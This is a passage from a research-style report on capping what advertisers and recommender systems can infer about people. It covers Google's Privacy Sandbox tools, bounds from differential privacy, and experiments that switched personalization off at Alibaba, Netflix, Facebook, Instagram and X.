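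The results depend heavily on assumptions. Google's own analysis, *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023), assumed that everyone visits both sites every week, which gives the attacker more data than usual. It also acknowledged that a better attack might succeed more often. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (2024) revised its results after Google's lead engineer on Topics found a bug in the simulation.

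Google's analysis deliberately measured only the risk of re-identification. A person may still reveal a topic that a manipulative advertiser can use, even if no tracker can re-identify them. On the same simplified assumptions, a site that receives three weekly topics has a 49 per cent chance of seeing any particular one of a person's top five. The random choice hides a steady interest about half the time, but the topics that do appear are usually real ones.

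### Remarketing inside the browser

The Privacy Sandbox had a separate tool, Protected Audience, for remarketing, or showing people ads for things they have already looked at. A shop could ask a visitor's browser to add the visitor to an interest group, such as people who had looked at a certain saucepan. The browser kept this membership private. When the visitor later opened a news site, the browser ran the auction between advertisers on the device, so it did not have to send the visitor's browsing history to a server.

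Protected Audience applied its k-anonymity threshold to the ad. A browser was supposed to show an ad only if enough other people were eligible to see it, which would prevent a seller from writing an ad for a single customer. If the threshold were 50, the seller could still write an ad for 50 customers who had each abandoned a full basket after midnight, and a large shop would easily find that many. Grib and colleagues report that several studies also found ways to extract information about users from the system or to build stable identifiers with it.

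### What the tools did to revenue

In an early experiment, Google compared cookies with a combination of Topics, the content of the page and identifiers supplied by publishers. With the combination, advertisers' spending on interest-based ads was 2 to 7 per cent lower than with cookies, and conversions per dollar were 1 to 3 per cent lower. The experiment does not show how much Topics contributed, since the other signals might account for most of the combination's performance.

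The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, supervised a larger round of tests in the first half of 2024. Chrome switched off third-party cookies for about 1 per cent of its traffic, and three quarters of the affected browsers had the new tools. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) reports the results for Google and 23 other companies. Publishers earned around 30 per cent less for each ad shown when the tools replaced third-party cookies.

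Google's own figures show how much the tools helped. The last column below is based on the CMA's estimates of how much the tools reduced each loss.

| Measure, compared with cookies | With the tools | Without the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers' spending, Google Ads | −11% | about −21% |
| Advertisers' spending, Display & Video 360 | −14% | about −24% |
| Publishers' revenue per ad shown, AdSense | −15% | about −18% |
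| Publishers' revenue per ad shown, Ad Manager | −27% | about −40% |

Remarketing suffered most because it depends on recognizing a particular person. Google's *Results from our display ads experiment with the Privacy Sandbox APIs* (2024) reports that campaigns using only remarketing kept 55 per cent of their spending in Google Ads and 49 per cent in Display & Video 360. Remarketing's larger losses probably explain why the falls PPC Land lists for three independent testers (42, 60 and 67 per cent) are so much bigger than Google's 14 per cent. The comparable tests that the CMA describes used Protected Audience, so it makes more sense to compare them with Google's remarketing losses of 45 and 51 per cent.

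These figures may overstate the long-run cost. Only a small share of browsers had lost their cookies, so advertisers could move their money to the rest, which would have been impossible if every browser had changed. Google expected the tools to perform better as more companies adopted them, and the CMA accepted that real-world results could have been better than the test results. Berke and Calacci cite studies that put publishers' total gain from targeted ads at only about 4 per cent, far below the losses in these tests. The cost of grouping people in advertising therefore remains uncertain, but companies deciding whether to adopt the tools had good reason to expect a loss.

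### Why Google retired the tools

In July 2024 Google gave up its plan to remove third-party cookies and said it would ask users to choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped the prompt as well. On 17 October 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced that Google would retire Topics, Protected Audience and most of the other tools, citing low adoption and industry feedback on their expected value.

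From June 2025 to January 2026, Grib and colleagues measured adoption by visiting the 10,000 most popular websites each week with an automated browser that accepted or refused cookies where it could. Protected Audience fell from about 8 per cent of sites to almost none by early August, well before the announcement. Topics declined more slowly and still ran on about 17 per cent of sites in January, but a few large advertising companies accounted for most of its use. Of the 265 organizations that had enrolled to use the restricted tools, only 41 were still using any of the Privacy Sandbox tools at the end of the study. Ordinary third-party cookies remained on at least 70 per cent of sites.

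Several things went wrong, and they matter to different degrees for manipulation.

Privacy leaks were mainly a problem for FLoC. Berke and Calacci suggest that leaks may have contributed to its cancellation, although Google did not confirm this. Leaks matter for manipulation because a company that can identify someone from a series of labels can add everything else it has on that person, which removes the limit on its information. Leaks were probably a minor reason for the end of Topics, and Chavez does not mention them.

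Lost revenue discouraged adoption. It is a poor measure of how much manipulation the tools prevented, because an advertiser may earn more from tracking either by showing people useful products or by exploiting their weaknesses. The large losses in remarketing suggest that companies would strongly resist limits on using a person's past behaviour.

Competitors also distrusted Google, which owned both the browser and a large advertising business. CMA (2025) describes the fear that Google would restrict tracking by others while keeping its own ability to track users. Google had made binding commitments in 2022 to prevent this, including limits on its own use of data once the cookies were gone. All 15 respondents opposed the CMA's decision to release Google from these commitments. In AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox*, James Rosewell, whose group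 had filed the original complaint, called Google "a known recidivist". A platform with detailed records of its own users could still manipulate them after forcing other companies to target groups, so an information cap has to cover the company that runs the system.

Topics and Protected Audience probably failed mainly because Chrome kept third-party cookies. Companies had little reason to rebuild their systems around tools that brought in less revenue while cookies still worked. A group label also doesn't protect users if the same advertiser can read an individual identifier alongside it. This kind of limit can work only if companies lose access to the unrestricted alternative, and Google never removed third-party cookies for most Chrome users.

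### Exploiting a group

Even a perfectly private version of FLoC or Topics would have left much manipulation possible. Google designed both to prevent tracking while still helping advertisers find receptive people. EFF warned that targeting people by traits linked to poor credit allows predatory ads for high-interest loans. An advertiser could do this without knowing what a cohort's number meant, by showing the ad to many cohorts and then spending its money on the ones that responded. It could also plausibly deny having targeted people for their debts, because it had selected them only by cohort number.

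Suppose 2 per cent of all users are compulsive gamblers and a casino finds a cohort in which 12 per cent are. By the earlier pooling calculation, the casino breaks even on advertising to all users if it gains 49 times as much from each gambler as it loses on each other person. For the cohort, it needs to gain only about 7 times as much. That loss is often little more than the price of showing an ad to someone who ignores it, while one compulsive gambler may be worth hundreds of dollars, so the casino could profit from advertising to either group.

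FLoC's check for sensitive cohorts came closer to a defence against this than its minimum cohort size did, because it limited how far a cohort could differ from the population. But even if the check had covered compulsive gambling, Google's threshold would have allowed a cohort with 12 per cent compulsive gamblers, compared with 2 per cent in the population. With a threshold of 1 percentage point, compulsive gamblers could have made up at most 3 per cent of any cohort, and the casino would have needed a ratio of at least 32. However, Google found in its preliminary analysis that lower thresholds blocked more cohorts, which leaves advertisers with fewer usable labels. Someone would also have to find out which users gamble compulsively, or at least which sites they visit, before the check could protect them.

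## Recommenders with differential privacy

Google's check for sensitive cohorts limited how far a group could differ from the population. Differential privacy can set a similar limit for each person and express it as a single number. This works only if the noise is added in the right place, and most private recommenders add it elsewhere.

*Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (McSherry and Mironov, 2009) adapted the leading algorithms from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, to limit what anyone could infer about the ratings behind the predictions. The service first computes statistics about all its users, such as how often people who like one film also like another, and adds noise to them. It then applies these noisy statistics to one person's exact ratings to choose her recommendations. Other people learn almost nothing about her ratings from the recommendations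 they see, but the service can still use all her ratings to decide what to show her.

A shop that trains its recommender with differential privacy could still learn from noisy totals that tired people overspend, then look up a tired customer's exact hours and send her an offer at midnight. Private training hides rare weaknesses. At ε = 0.1, the noise changes a count by about 10, so the shop could not reliably detect a pattern shared by a dozen customers. But if one user in 300 is vulnerable, a service with 30 million users has 100,000 vulnerable users, and noise of about 10 would not hide a pattern they share.

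Joint differential privacy has the same gap, and there it is deliberate. Let M₋ᵢ(D) stand for the recommendations that everyone except user i receives when the service holds the dataset D. The service satisfies the definition if, for every user i and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in i's data,

Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality excludes user i's own recommendations, because they have to reflect her tastes to be useful to her. The definition protects her from other users, even if they all compare what they see, but not from the service.

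Two other designs do limit targeting. In the first, local differential privacy, the service receives only noisy data, so the limit holds however it processes that data later. In the second, the service keeps exact data but must restrict how much a person's own output depends on it.

### A bound on targeting

Suppose that a vulnerable person receives a manipulative message with probability v, and a resistant person receives it with probability r. If the guarantee covers a person's whole record, replacing the resistant person's record with the vulnerable person's can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. Therefore

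v ≤ e^ε × r.

This holds for every such pair of people, so it also holds for the averages of the two groups. If the message reaches 1 per cent of resistant users, ε = 1 allows it to reach at most 2.7 per cent of vulnerable ones. At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, so the guarantee would allow the message to reach practically every vulnerable user.

The bound also changes the earlier pooling calculation, in which a seller gains a from each exploitable user and loses b on each of the others. A seller who can reach exploitable users e^ε times as often profits from manipulation if

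a/b > (1 − p)/(p × e^ε).

If 2 per cent of users are exploitable, the break-even ratio is 49 under perfect pooling, 18 at ε = 1 and 2.4 at ε = 3.

Unlike most of the caps so far, this one does not require anyone to list the sensitive traits. It limits targeting by favourite colour as strictly as targeting by gullibility. However, it has to cover everything the system receives about a person, including what she types in the current session. It also allows a seller to send the same manipulative message to everyone, since v and r are then equal. And it restricts useful offers as much as harmful ones. If the shop shows size 5 shoes to 1 per cent of customers with other sizes, at ε = 1 it can show them to at most 2.7 per cent of the customers they would fit.

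### How budgets add up

The guarantee weakens each time a system draws on the same data. If each day's offers satisfy ε = 0.1, the allowed ratio is e^0.1 after one day and e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2 after two, so the epsilons add. After 100 days the total is 10 and the allowed ratio is about 22,000, so a strict daily cap guarantees almost nothing over a few months.

The total describes the worst case, and a system may learn much more slowly. Suppose a customer's phone reports each day whether she tends to overspend when tired, using local noise at ε = 0.1. Each report is right 52.5 per cent of the time. A shop that took the majority answer from 100 reports would be right about 69 per cent of the time, and about 94 per cent of the time with 1,000. The phone could prevent this by drawing the noise once and repeating the same answer every day. That works for a stable trait, but not for a mood, which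 needs a new report each time it changes.

### Why accurate recommendations need a large epsilon

Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Preserving Utility and Privacy in Personalized Social Recommendations*, asked how much accuracy a social network must give up to keep the links between its users private. In the final version (2011), they concluded that good private recommendations are possible only for a small share of users or with weak privacy.

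For example, suppose a network with a million members suggests to each person the member who shares the most friends with her. One member has 10 friends. There are nearly a million strangers, and the probabilities of suggesting them to her add up to at most 1, so at least one stranger has a chance of no more than about one in a million. Adding about 12 links would make this stranger the best suggestion. Under differential privacy, each added link can multiply the chance by at most e^ε, so the network would then suggest this stranger with a probability of at most about e^(12ε)/1,000,000. To do so half the time, it needs an ε of at least about 1.1.

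Someone with three friends needs about 2.6, because fewer changes would turn a stranger into the best suggestion. With 100 friends, 0.13 could be enough. These figures are for protecting one link at a time, so the guarantee for all of a person's links is much weaker.

A limit on targeting has to cover the whole record, which makes accuracy harder still. Suppose a shop chooses one of n products for each customer, and each product is the right one for somebody. If the shop picks a customer's right product with probability c, it must show that product to every other customer with a probability of at least c/e^ε. Each customer's probabilities add up to 1, so the shop cannot guarantee everyone a chance better than

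c = e^ε / (e^ε + n − 1).

The table compares this limit with the bound on targeting.

| ε | Most vulnerable users a message can reach if it reaches 1% of resistant ones | Best chance of the right product out of 1,000 | Best chance of the right category out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 3 | 20% | 2% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 13% | 94% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 75% | almost 100% |

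An ε large enough for the shop to usually find the right product among 1,000 no longer limits targeting. Choosing among ten broad categories works much better, and ε = 3 still gives some protection.

The same logic makes the best private policy coarse. *Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommender Systems*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues, presents a theoretical model in which a customer's own recommendations must be differentially private because an attacker might intercept them. The optimal policy sets a threshold in her ranking of the products, then recommends every product above it with the same probability and every product below it with the same lower probability. For instance, with 1,000 products and ε = 3, a shop that favoured a customer's top 50 would show her one of them about 51 per cent of the time, but would show her favourite no more often than her fiftieth choice.

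If prices are fixed, this policy leaves customers worse off because the recommended products suit them less well. If retailers can change their prices, customers may end up better or worse off, since more accurate recommendations also push prices up. A cap could therefore save customers some money even if nobody was manipulating them.

### Measured accuracy

Experiments often find small losses at low epsilons, but most of them protect single ratings or the training process instead of limiting what a service can do with a person's whole record. Their results therefore may not contradict the limits above.

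Müllner, Kowald and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, added noise to a million film ratings from the MovieLens website before training a recommender on them. They kept each rating with some probability and otherwise replaced it with a random score for a film the user had not rated. They then measured how well the recommender predicted ratings and how well a separate program inferred users' gender from the noisy data.

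| ε for each rating | Share of ratings replaced | Increase in prediction error | Accuracy at inferring gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | – | 74.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.9% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 12% | 2.5% | 73.9% |
| 1 | 27% | 5.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 10.4% | 71.8% |

Even the strongest privacy setting raised the average error only from 0.69 to 0.76 stars, but it barely protected users' gender from being inferred. One reason is that users had rated about 166 films each. With a privacy budget of 0.1 per rating, the total for a whole profile is 16.6, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy.

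The replacement method also gives less privacy than its stated ε implies. At the 0.1 setting, a film the user had rated stays in her profile about 52 per cent of the time. The 79 or so replacements come from more than 3,500 other films, so any particular film she had not rated appears only about 2 per cent of the time. A rated film is therefore about 24 times as likely to appear as an unrated one, whereas ε = 0.1 should allow a ratio of no more than 1.11.

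Müllner and colleagues found that gender was harder to infer when they added noise only to the 70 per cent of each user's ratings most typical of the user's gender than when they added it to all of them. Adding noise to every rating also replaced the untypical films, which had been helping to disguise the user. But this method requires knowing every user's gender and protects only that trait. A regulator would need to know each person's weakness to hide it in the same way.

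Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, compared local noise with private training in four recommenders, using ratings from MovieLens and the review site Yelp. Private training limits how much each example can change the model and adds noise to every update. With private training, the best model, a neural network, lost less than 10 per cent of its ranking quality at ε of about 1. Two older models lost more, and the fourth did badly on Yelp with or without noise.

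This is the most encouraging result for private training, but it is not evidence that a strict cap on targeting would do little harm to recommendation quality. The ε protects a single interaction, while MovieLens users had about 138 each, and the trained model can still use a person's full history to target her. Local noise limits what the service receives, and it gave better rankings than private training in several combinations of model and dataset. But Parsarad and Wagner warn that the same ε may not give the same protection in both methods.

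Jha and Gummadilli (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Recommender Systems Balancing Personalization with Privacy*, sorted 5,000 invented shoppers into groups such as frequent buyers and bargain hunters, trained models on each group's data separately, and merged the noisy updates. At ε = 5, ranking quality fell by 5 to 10 per cent in the three models they tested. For a sample customer, ranking quality fell sharply once ε was below 2.

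The data were small and synthetic. In one model, noise raised the share of relevant products in the top ten from 10.5 to 17.5 per cent, which seems odd. Jha and Gummadilli think the noise had a smoothing effect, but the measurements may be unstable. The noise in this framework again protects the training data and does not restrict a customer's own recommendations. Even if it did, ε = 5 would allow a ratio of 148. The cohorts would not necessarily help either, because the researchers grouped customers partly by whether they shopped impulsively, which a manipulative seller would want to know.

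The evidence also comes from a narrow range of products. *Differential privacy in collaborative filtering recommender systems* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 papers, of which 19 used film data, only one used advertising data and only one used health data. An error of a tenth of a star matters little when someone is choosing a film, but a comparable error would be harder to accept in health advice, where targeting could also do more harm to vulnerable people.

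### People with unusual tastes

Noise affects some users more than others. Parsarad and Wagner grouped users by how popular their choices were. The most popular fifth of items made up less than half of what "niche" users had rated, compared with more than 85 per cent for "blockbuster" users. Niche users got the worst rankings from every model on both datasets. With the two older methods, they also lost the most accuracy when the researchers added noise.

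Part of the gap is unrelated to privacy. The models ranked unpopular items badly even with little noise, so relaxing the guarantee mainly improved recommendations of popular items. But noise makes the gap harder to close, because a system has few like-minded people to learn from when someone's tastes are rare. Machanavajjhala and colleagues' argument has a similar consequence for people with few friends. A strict cap would therefore worsen recommendations more for a fan of obscure films than for someone who watches whatever is popular, and average accuracy would not show this difference.

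### Fake viewing histories

Users can also add noise themselves, without waiting for a company to do it. Zhang, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *A Utility-Preserving Obfuscation Approach for YouTube Recommendations*, built a tool called De-Harpo that plays extra videos in the background to mislead YouTube about a person's interests. It works in two steps:

1. A program trained by reinforcement learning picks fake videos that should change YouTube's recommendations as much as possible.
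2. A second program on the user's device compares the real history, the mixed history and the resulting recommendations. It estimates which topics YouTube would have recommended without the fake videos, and fills the list with videos on those topics.

YouTube cannot carry out the second step because it does not know which videos the person chose to watch. The researchers tested the tool with 20,000 artificial or reconstructed profiles and the histories of 936 real users. The fake videos distorted the recommended topics by up to 87 per cent, where 100 per cent is the difference between the topics recommended to two random users. The second program recovered up to 90 per cent of the original recommendations.

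These results are averages, with no guarantee for any individual. Zhang and colleagues rejected differential privacy because it would have required an enormous number of fake videos. They also assumed that YouTube could not see what the person did elsewhere on the web.

De-Harpo shows that a user can get personalized recommendations even if the service lacks an accurate profile of her, because her own device does the personalizing. This largely avoids the trade-off in the table above for privacy, but it helps less against manipulation, because the second program is designed to restore what YouTube would have shown. If YouTube would have filled a compulsive gambler's page with gambling videos, a successful reconstruction would bring them back. A device could instead choose videos based on what the user says she wants, but somebody would have to build that program and keep its goals separate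 from the platform's.

### Privacy and unequal treatment

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, has argued that privacy tools leave this kind of problem unsolved. In *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*, Dwork and Mulligan (2013) object that debates about big data focus on control over personal information, when much of the harm comes from how companies classify people and use those classifications. The classifications can put people at a disadvantage whether or not the company obtained its data with permission. Dwork and Mulligan note that advertising systems designed for privacy treat tracking and optimization as acceptable as long as the companies do not know who the target is.

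Dwork and Mulligan add that privacy can make unfair treatment harder to find. Suppose a shop never asks about gender but gives discounts to people who buy free weights and men's shirts, so the discounts go mainly to men. To show this, an auditor needs to know which customers are men. Dwork and Mulligan also point out that targeting and segmentation use personal data but don't require it, and that people often choose to limit themselves to narrow circles of information.

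This is a sound objection to private training, joint differential privacy and Chrome's cohorts, all of which leave a company free to treat people differently after sorting them. It is weaker against a bound on a person's own output, because that bound limits how differently people can be treated. If 10 per cent of women received the discount, ε = 0.1 would allow at most about 11 per cent of men to receive it, and the shop could comply without recording anyone's gender. An auditor could check compliance by submitting invented customer records and comparing the offers, much like the "test files" that Dwork and Mulligan recommend.

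Their own remedy goes further than a uniform bound. They suggest that people outside the company, such as policymakers, should define a metric of who must be treated alike. Such a metric can replace the fixed ε in the earlier inequality:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(d(x, y)) × Pr[M(y) ∈ S],

where M(x) is what person x receives and d(x, y) is the distance that the metric sets between x and y. A uniform cap gives every pair of people the same distance. A better metric could set a large distance between customers with different shoe sizes and a very small one between customers who differ only in how tired they are. The shop could then recommend shoes that fit but could not save its offers for the customer's weak moments.

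Whoever writes this metric would have to decide which differences between people a seller may use. That requires judging which influences are acceptable, a problem that a uniform cap avoids. A permitted difference could also reveal a weakness. If people who overspend at night also buy more kitchenware, a metric that lets offers vary freely with an interest in kitchenware gives the seller a way to find them.

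## Services that switched personalization off

Under the strictest information cap, a service shows every user the same content. Alibaba tried this on its home page for a day, and researchers at Netflix have estimated how it would affect viewing. Other researchers have moved users of Facebook, Instagram and X to feeds sorted by time. This removes less personalization, because the feed still depends on the accounts a person follows.

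### A day of shopping without personal data

On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba stopped using some customers' personal data to choose the products on their home pages. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun et al., 2023) reports the experiment, which covered 555,800 people. For about half of them, the recommendation algorithm worked as usual, using their demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the rest, it had data only on products and merchants, so it recommended whatever was popular.

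Without personalization, people clicked on 1.1 per cent of the products they saw on the home page, compared with 4.5 per cent in the other group. The value of home-page sales fell by 81 per cent, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works. The fall was 90 per cent for small and medium-sized sellers and 79 per cent for leading sellers. The number of different products on offer fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and 1,000 of them filled 90 per cent of the places. Browsing and buying fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns, according to a summary from USC Marshall (2023).

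Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, examined how the same customers used the search bar, which worked as before. Their purchases through search rose by 6.4 per cent, which made up for 53 per cent of the lost home-page sales. If the 6.4 per cent refers to sales value, search was already by far the larger channel, and the totals are roughly as follows:

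| Average sales per customer (researchers' units) | With personal data | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | 1.36 | 0.26 | −81% |
| Search | about 9.1 | about 9.7 | +6% |
| Both | about 10.5 | about 10.0 | −5% |

A customer who searches for "saucepan" has told the shop what she wants, so the shop needs her history less. A cap that limits what a shop infers but still lets customers ask for things might cause a much smaller loss than the home-page figures suggest. The loss would exceed 5 per cent if the cap also kept personal data out of search results, which this experiment did not do. The experiment also lasted only one day, so Alibaba had no time to design a better home page for anonymous visitors, and customers had no time to leave for a competitor.

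Even without personal data, a shop can evidently change what its customers look for, though it cannot choose which customers to influence. When the home page used no personal data, its popularity-based list showed customers four times as many groceries and furniture items, because these appeal to almost everyone. Customers then searched for 20 per cent more products in those categories. Their queries also became more generic, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the list had given them new wants. In categories such as clothing, customers saw 90 per cent fewer products and searched for 9 per cent more.

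### Netflix with simpler recommendations

Netflix did not switch its recommender off. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, instead built a model from the viewing of about 2 million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix. In their model, a subscriber chooses each day between some 7,000 titles and watching nothing, and the appeal of a title is

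appeal = fit with the subscriber's tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance.

The model works out people's tastes from their viewing history. It can separate the bonus from those tastes because Netflix adds some random variation to its recommendations. To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week experiment that showed certain kinds of title more often, with about a million users in each group. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices.

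The researchers then replaced the recommendations in the model with three simpler kinds. Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day.

| Recommendations | Engagement | Concentration of viewing on a few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Older personalized method | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

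In the model, 84 per cent of engagement remains even when recommendations are random, because people can still search for titles or continue a series. About 80 per cent of viewing hours on Netflix start from recommendations, but most people who lost a good recommendation would apparently find something else to watch. The true losses would probably be larger, because the model doesn't account for people trusting recommendations less as they get worse.

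Zielnicki and colleagues also estimated how much of a recommendation's effect depends on choosing the right person. Recommending a title to an average subscriber roughly triples the small chance that they will watch it. In percentage points, the effect on the people Netflix chooses is about seven times as large. In the persuasion trials, by contrast, personal data accounted for only about 5 per cent of a chatbot's effect on political opinions, probably because people differ far more in which films they enjoy than in which arguments convince them. The model also contributes to the gap because it gives everyone the same bonus for a recommended title, and that bonus makes the most difference to people who were already inclined to watch.

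If a person's weak moments vary as much as their taste in films, the Netflix figure may be the better guide to manipulation. Nobody has measured which of the two cases manipulation resembles more.

### Removing only some of the data

Most proposed caps would leave a company with some information about each person, so it should lose some of the benefit of full personalization, but less than if it showed everyone the same popular list. Matrix factorization, the older method in the table, describes each viewer by a short list of taste scores. It avoids 8 of the 12 percentage points lost with the popular list, which suggests that a rough description of someone's tastes provides most of the benefit.

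This is weak evidence about caps, because the older method uses the same kind of viewing history and only extracts less from it. Researchers could run a better test with the same model by dividing the subscribers into 10, 1,000 or 100,000 groups, recommending to each group its most popular titles, and measuring how quickly the 12 per cent loss shrinks as the number of groups increases. If ten groups recovered most of the loss, Netflix could set a minimum group size in the millions and still avoid most of it.

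A fixed limit might also protect users less over time. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other received every improvement Netflix made. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues' explanation is that a better algorithm needs less data on a title to find the people who would like it. The experiment did not remove any personal data. But if better algorithms also need less data on a person, they will infer more from the data a limit allows, and regulators would have to tighten the limit to keep the same protection.

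### Facebook and Instagram in order of time

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's opinions change when a service stops choosing content for them, which sales and viewing figures do not show. Around the 2020 US election, they moved a random selection of consenting users from the default feed to one that put the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months and involved about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

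People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the two platforms, and some of the time they saved went to competitors. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports increases of 36 per cent for TikTok and 20 per cent for YouTube. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. Political polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

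In UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics who led the wider project said they did not know why. Three months may have been too short, or the platforms may already have had their effect over many years. The chronological feed also did not completely remove the algorithm's influence, because participants still saw posts by friends whose own feeds the algorithm ranked.

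*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) raised another problem with the experiment. Guess and colleagues did not report 63 emergency changes that Meta made to Facebook's ordinary feed while the experiment was running, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in this period.

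Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 per cent fall, the ordinary feed would have contained only about 22 per cent less without them (0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78). This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods do not match exactly. The changes also meant that the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean version of the algorithmic one, so it may have missed an effect on attitudes of leaving the normal version.

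Caps on user data are also hard to judge from Facebook's switch to a chronological feed. The algorithm had ranked posts using information about each user, and the switch both removed that information and changed the ranking rule, so any effect could come from either change.

Other experiments changed what people saw without limiting the data held about them. In one of the Meta studies that Iyer summarizes, Facebook removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. The share of content from untrustworthy news sources fell from 6.2 to 2.5 per cent, and users spent only about 5 per cent less time on the platform, although they knew less about the news. Another study cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. To make the feed less one-sided, Meta had to use personal data to predict each user's politics. The Decoder's *Study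 shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment with 1,256 X users in which moving posts expressing partisan hostility up or down changed how people felt about the other party. A company can therefore make a feed considerably better or worse without changing how much it knows about its users.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook and Instagram experiment only moved people off an algorithmic feed, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switches in both directions. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study.

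When people who were used to the chronological feed switched to the algorithm, their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on average. For example, 25 per cent of them found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. When people who were used to the algorithm switched to the chronological feed, their views did not detectably change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size. Neither switch affected partisanship or hostility between the parties.

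Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After several weeks on the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Some of the algorithm's influence therefore remains after it is switched off. This could also explain the null result on Facebook. In an earlier experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, people who left Facebook altogether did become less polarized, and leaving also removes the followed accounts.

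If this explanation is right, a cap would protect new users more than existing ones. A company that stopped using personal data would still show existing users the accounts it had led them to follow. The explanation is uncertain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may simply react differently to an algorithm.

It is also unclear how much of X's influence depended on personal data. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. X could produce a similar tilt by applying one rule to everybody. But the algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly, and the change in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. A third feed that ranked posts by general popularity, without data about the reader, could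 settle the question. Comparing it with the algorithmic feed would show the effect of the data, and comparing it with the chronological feed would show the effect of the ranking rule.

### Lost value or lost compulsion

Companies treat lower engagement as a loss, but it may benefit users. A 12 per cent fall in engagement on Netflix could mean that people failed to find films they would have loved, or that they went to bed on time. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about users' welfare from their figures.

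The model that Aridor and colleagues use to explain their own experiment makes the ambiguity easy to see. A title has a true value U to the viewer, and a recommendation adds a bonus b when she decides what to do:

V = U + b.

If no other title appeals to her more, she watches the recommended title whenever V is above 0, which is the value of doing something else. Suppose U is −1 and b is 2. She watches and engagement rises, although by her own true values she would have been better off not watching. The same holds for any title with U between −b and 0. Aridor and colleagues interpret b as the search effort that a recommendation saves, which is a real benefit. For a midnight offer to a tired customer, b would be closer to temptation, but the engagement figures would look the same.

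Some of the experiments give hints about whether the activity that personalization adds is good for users. At Alibaba, about half of the lost home-page sales returned through search, and people probably wanted most of what they took the trouble to search for. The other half would include both impulse purchases that customers were better off without and useful products they did not know existed. On X, the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations without a significant effect on wellbeing, so the extra use was probably neither very good nor very bad for the average person, though it could have harmed a small group. The move from Facebook and Instagram to TikTok and YouTube suggests that limiting one service may partly shift a habit to another.

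Asking people afterwards would separate value from compulsion more directly. A shop could repeat Alibaba's experiment and compare how many purchases each group returned, or ask a month later which ones they would make again. A video service could ask subscribers the next morning whether they were glad they had watched. If customers regretted personalized purchases no more often than other purchases, then the sales lost by switching personalization off would be purchases they valued. Researchers would need each person's answers, not only the average, to find the few who buy compulsively. The test would be especially useful on short-video services such as TikTok, which choose the next clip largely from how people reacted to earlier ones and leave little time to decide whether to watch it.

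## Laws that restrict profiling in feeds and advertising

Personalization raises engagement and sales, so companies have little reason to limit it unless a law requires them to. The table compares the main laws that restrict it.

| Law | What a system may not use | Who is covered | Default or on request | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA), feeds | Profiling | Users of the largest platforms | On request | In force |
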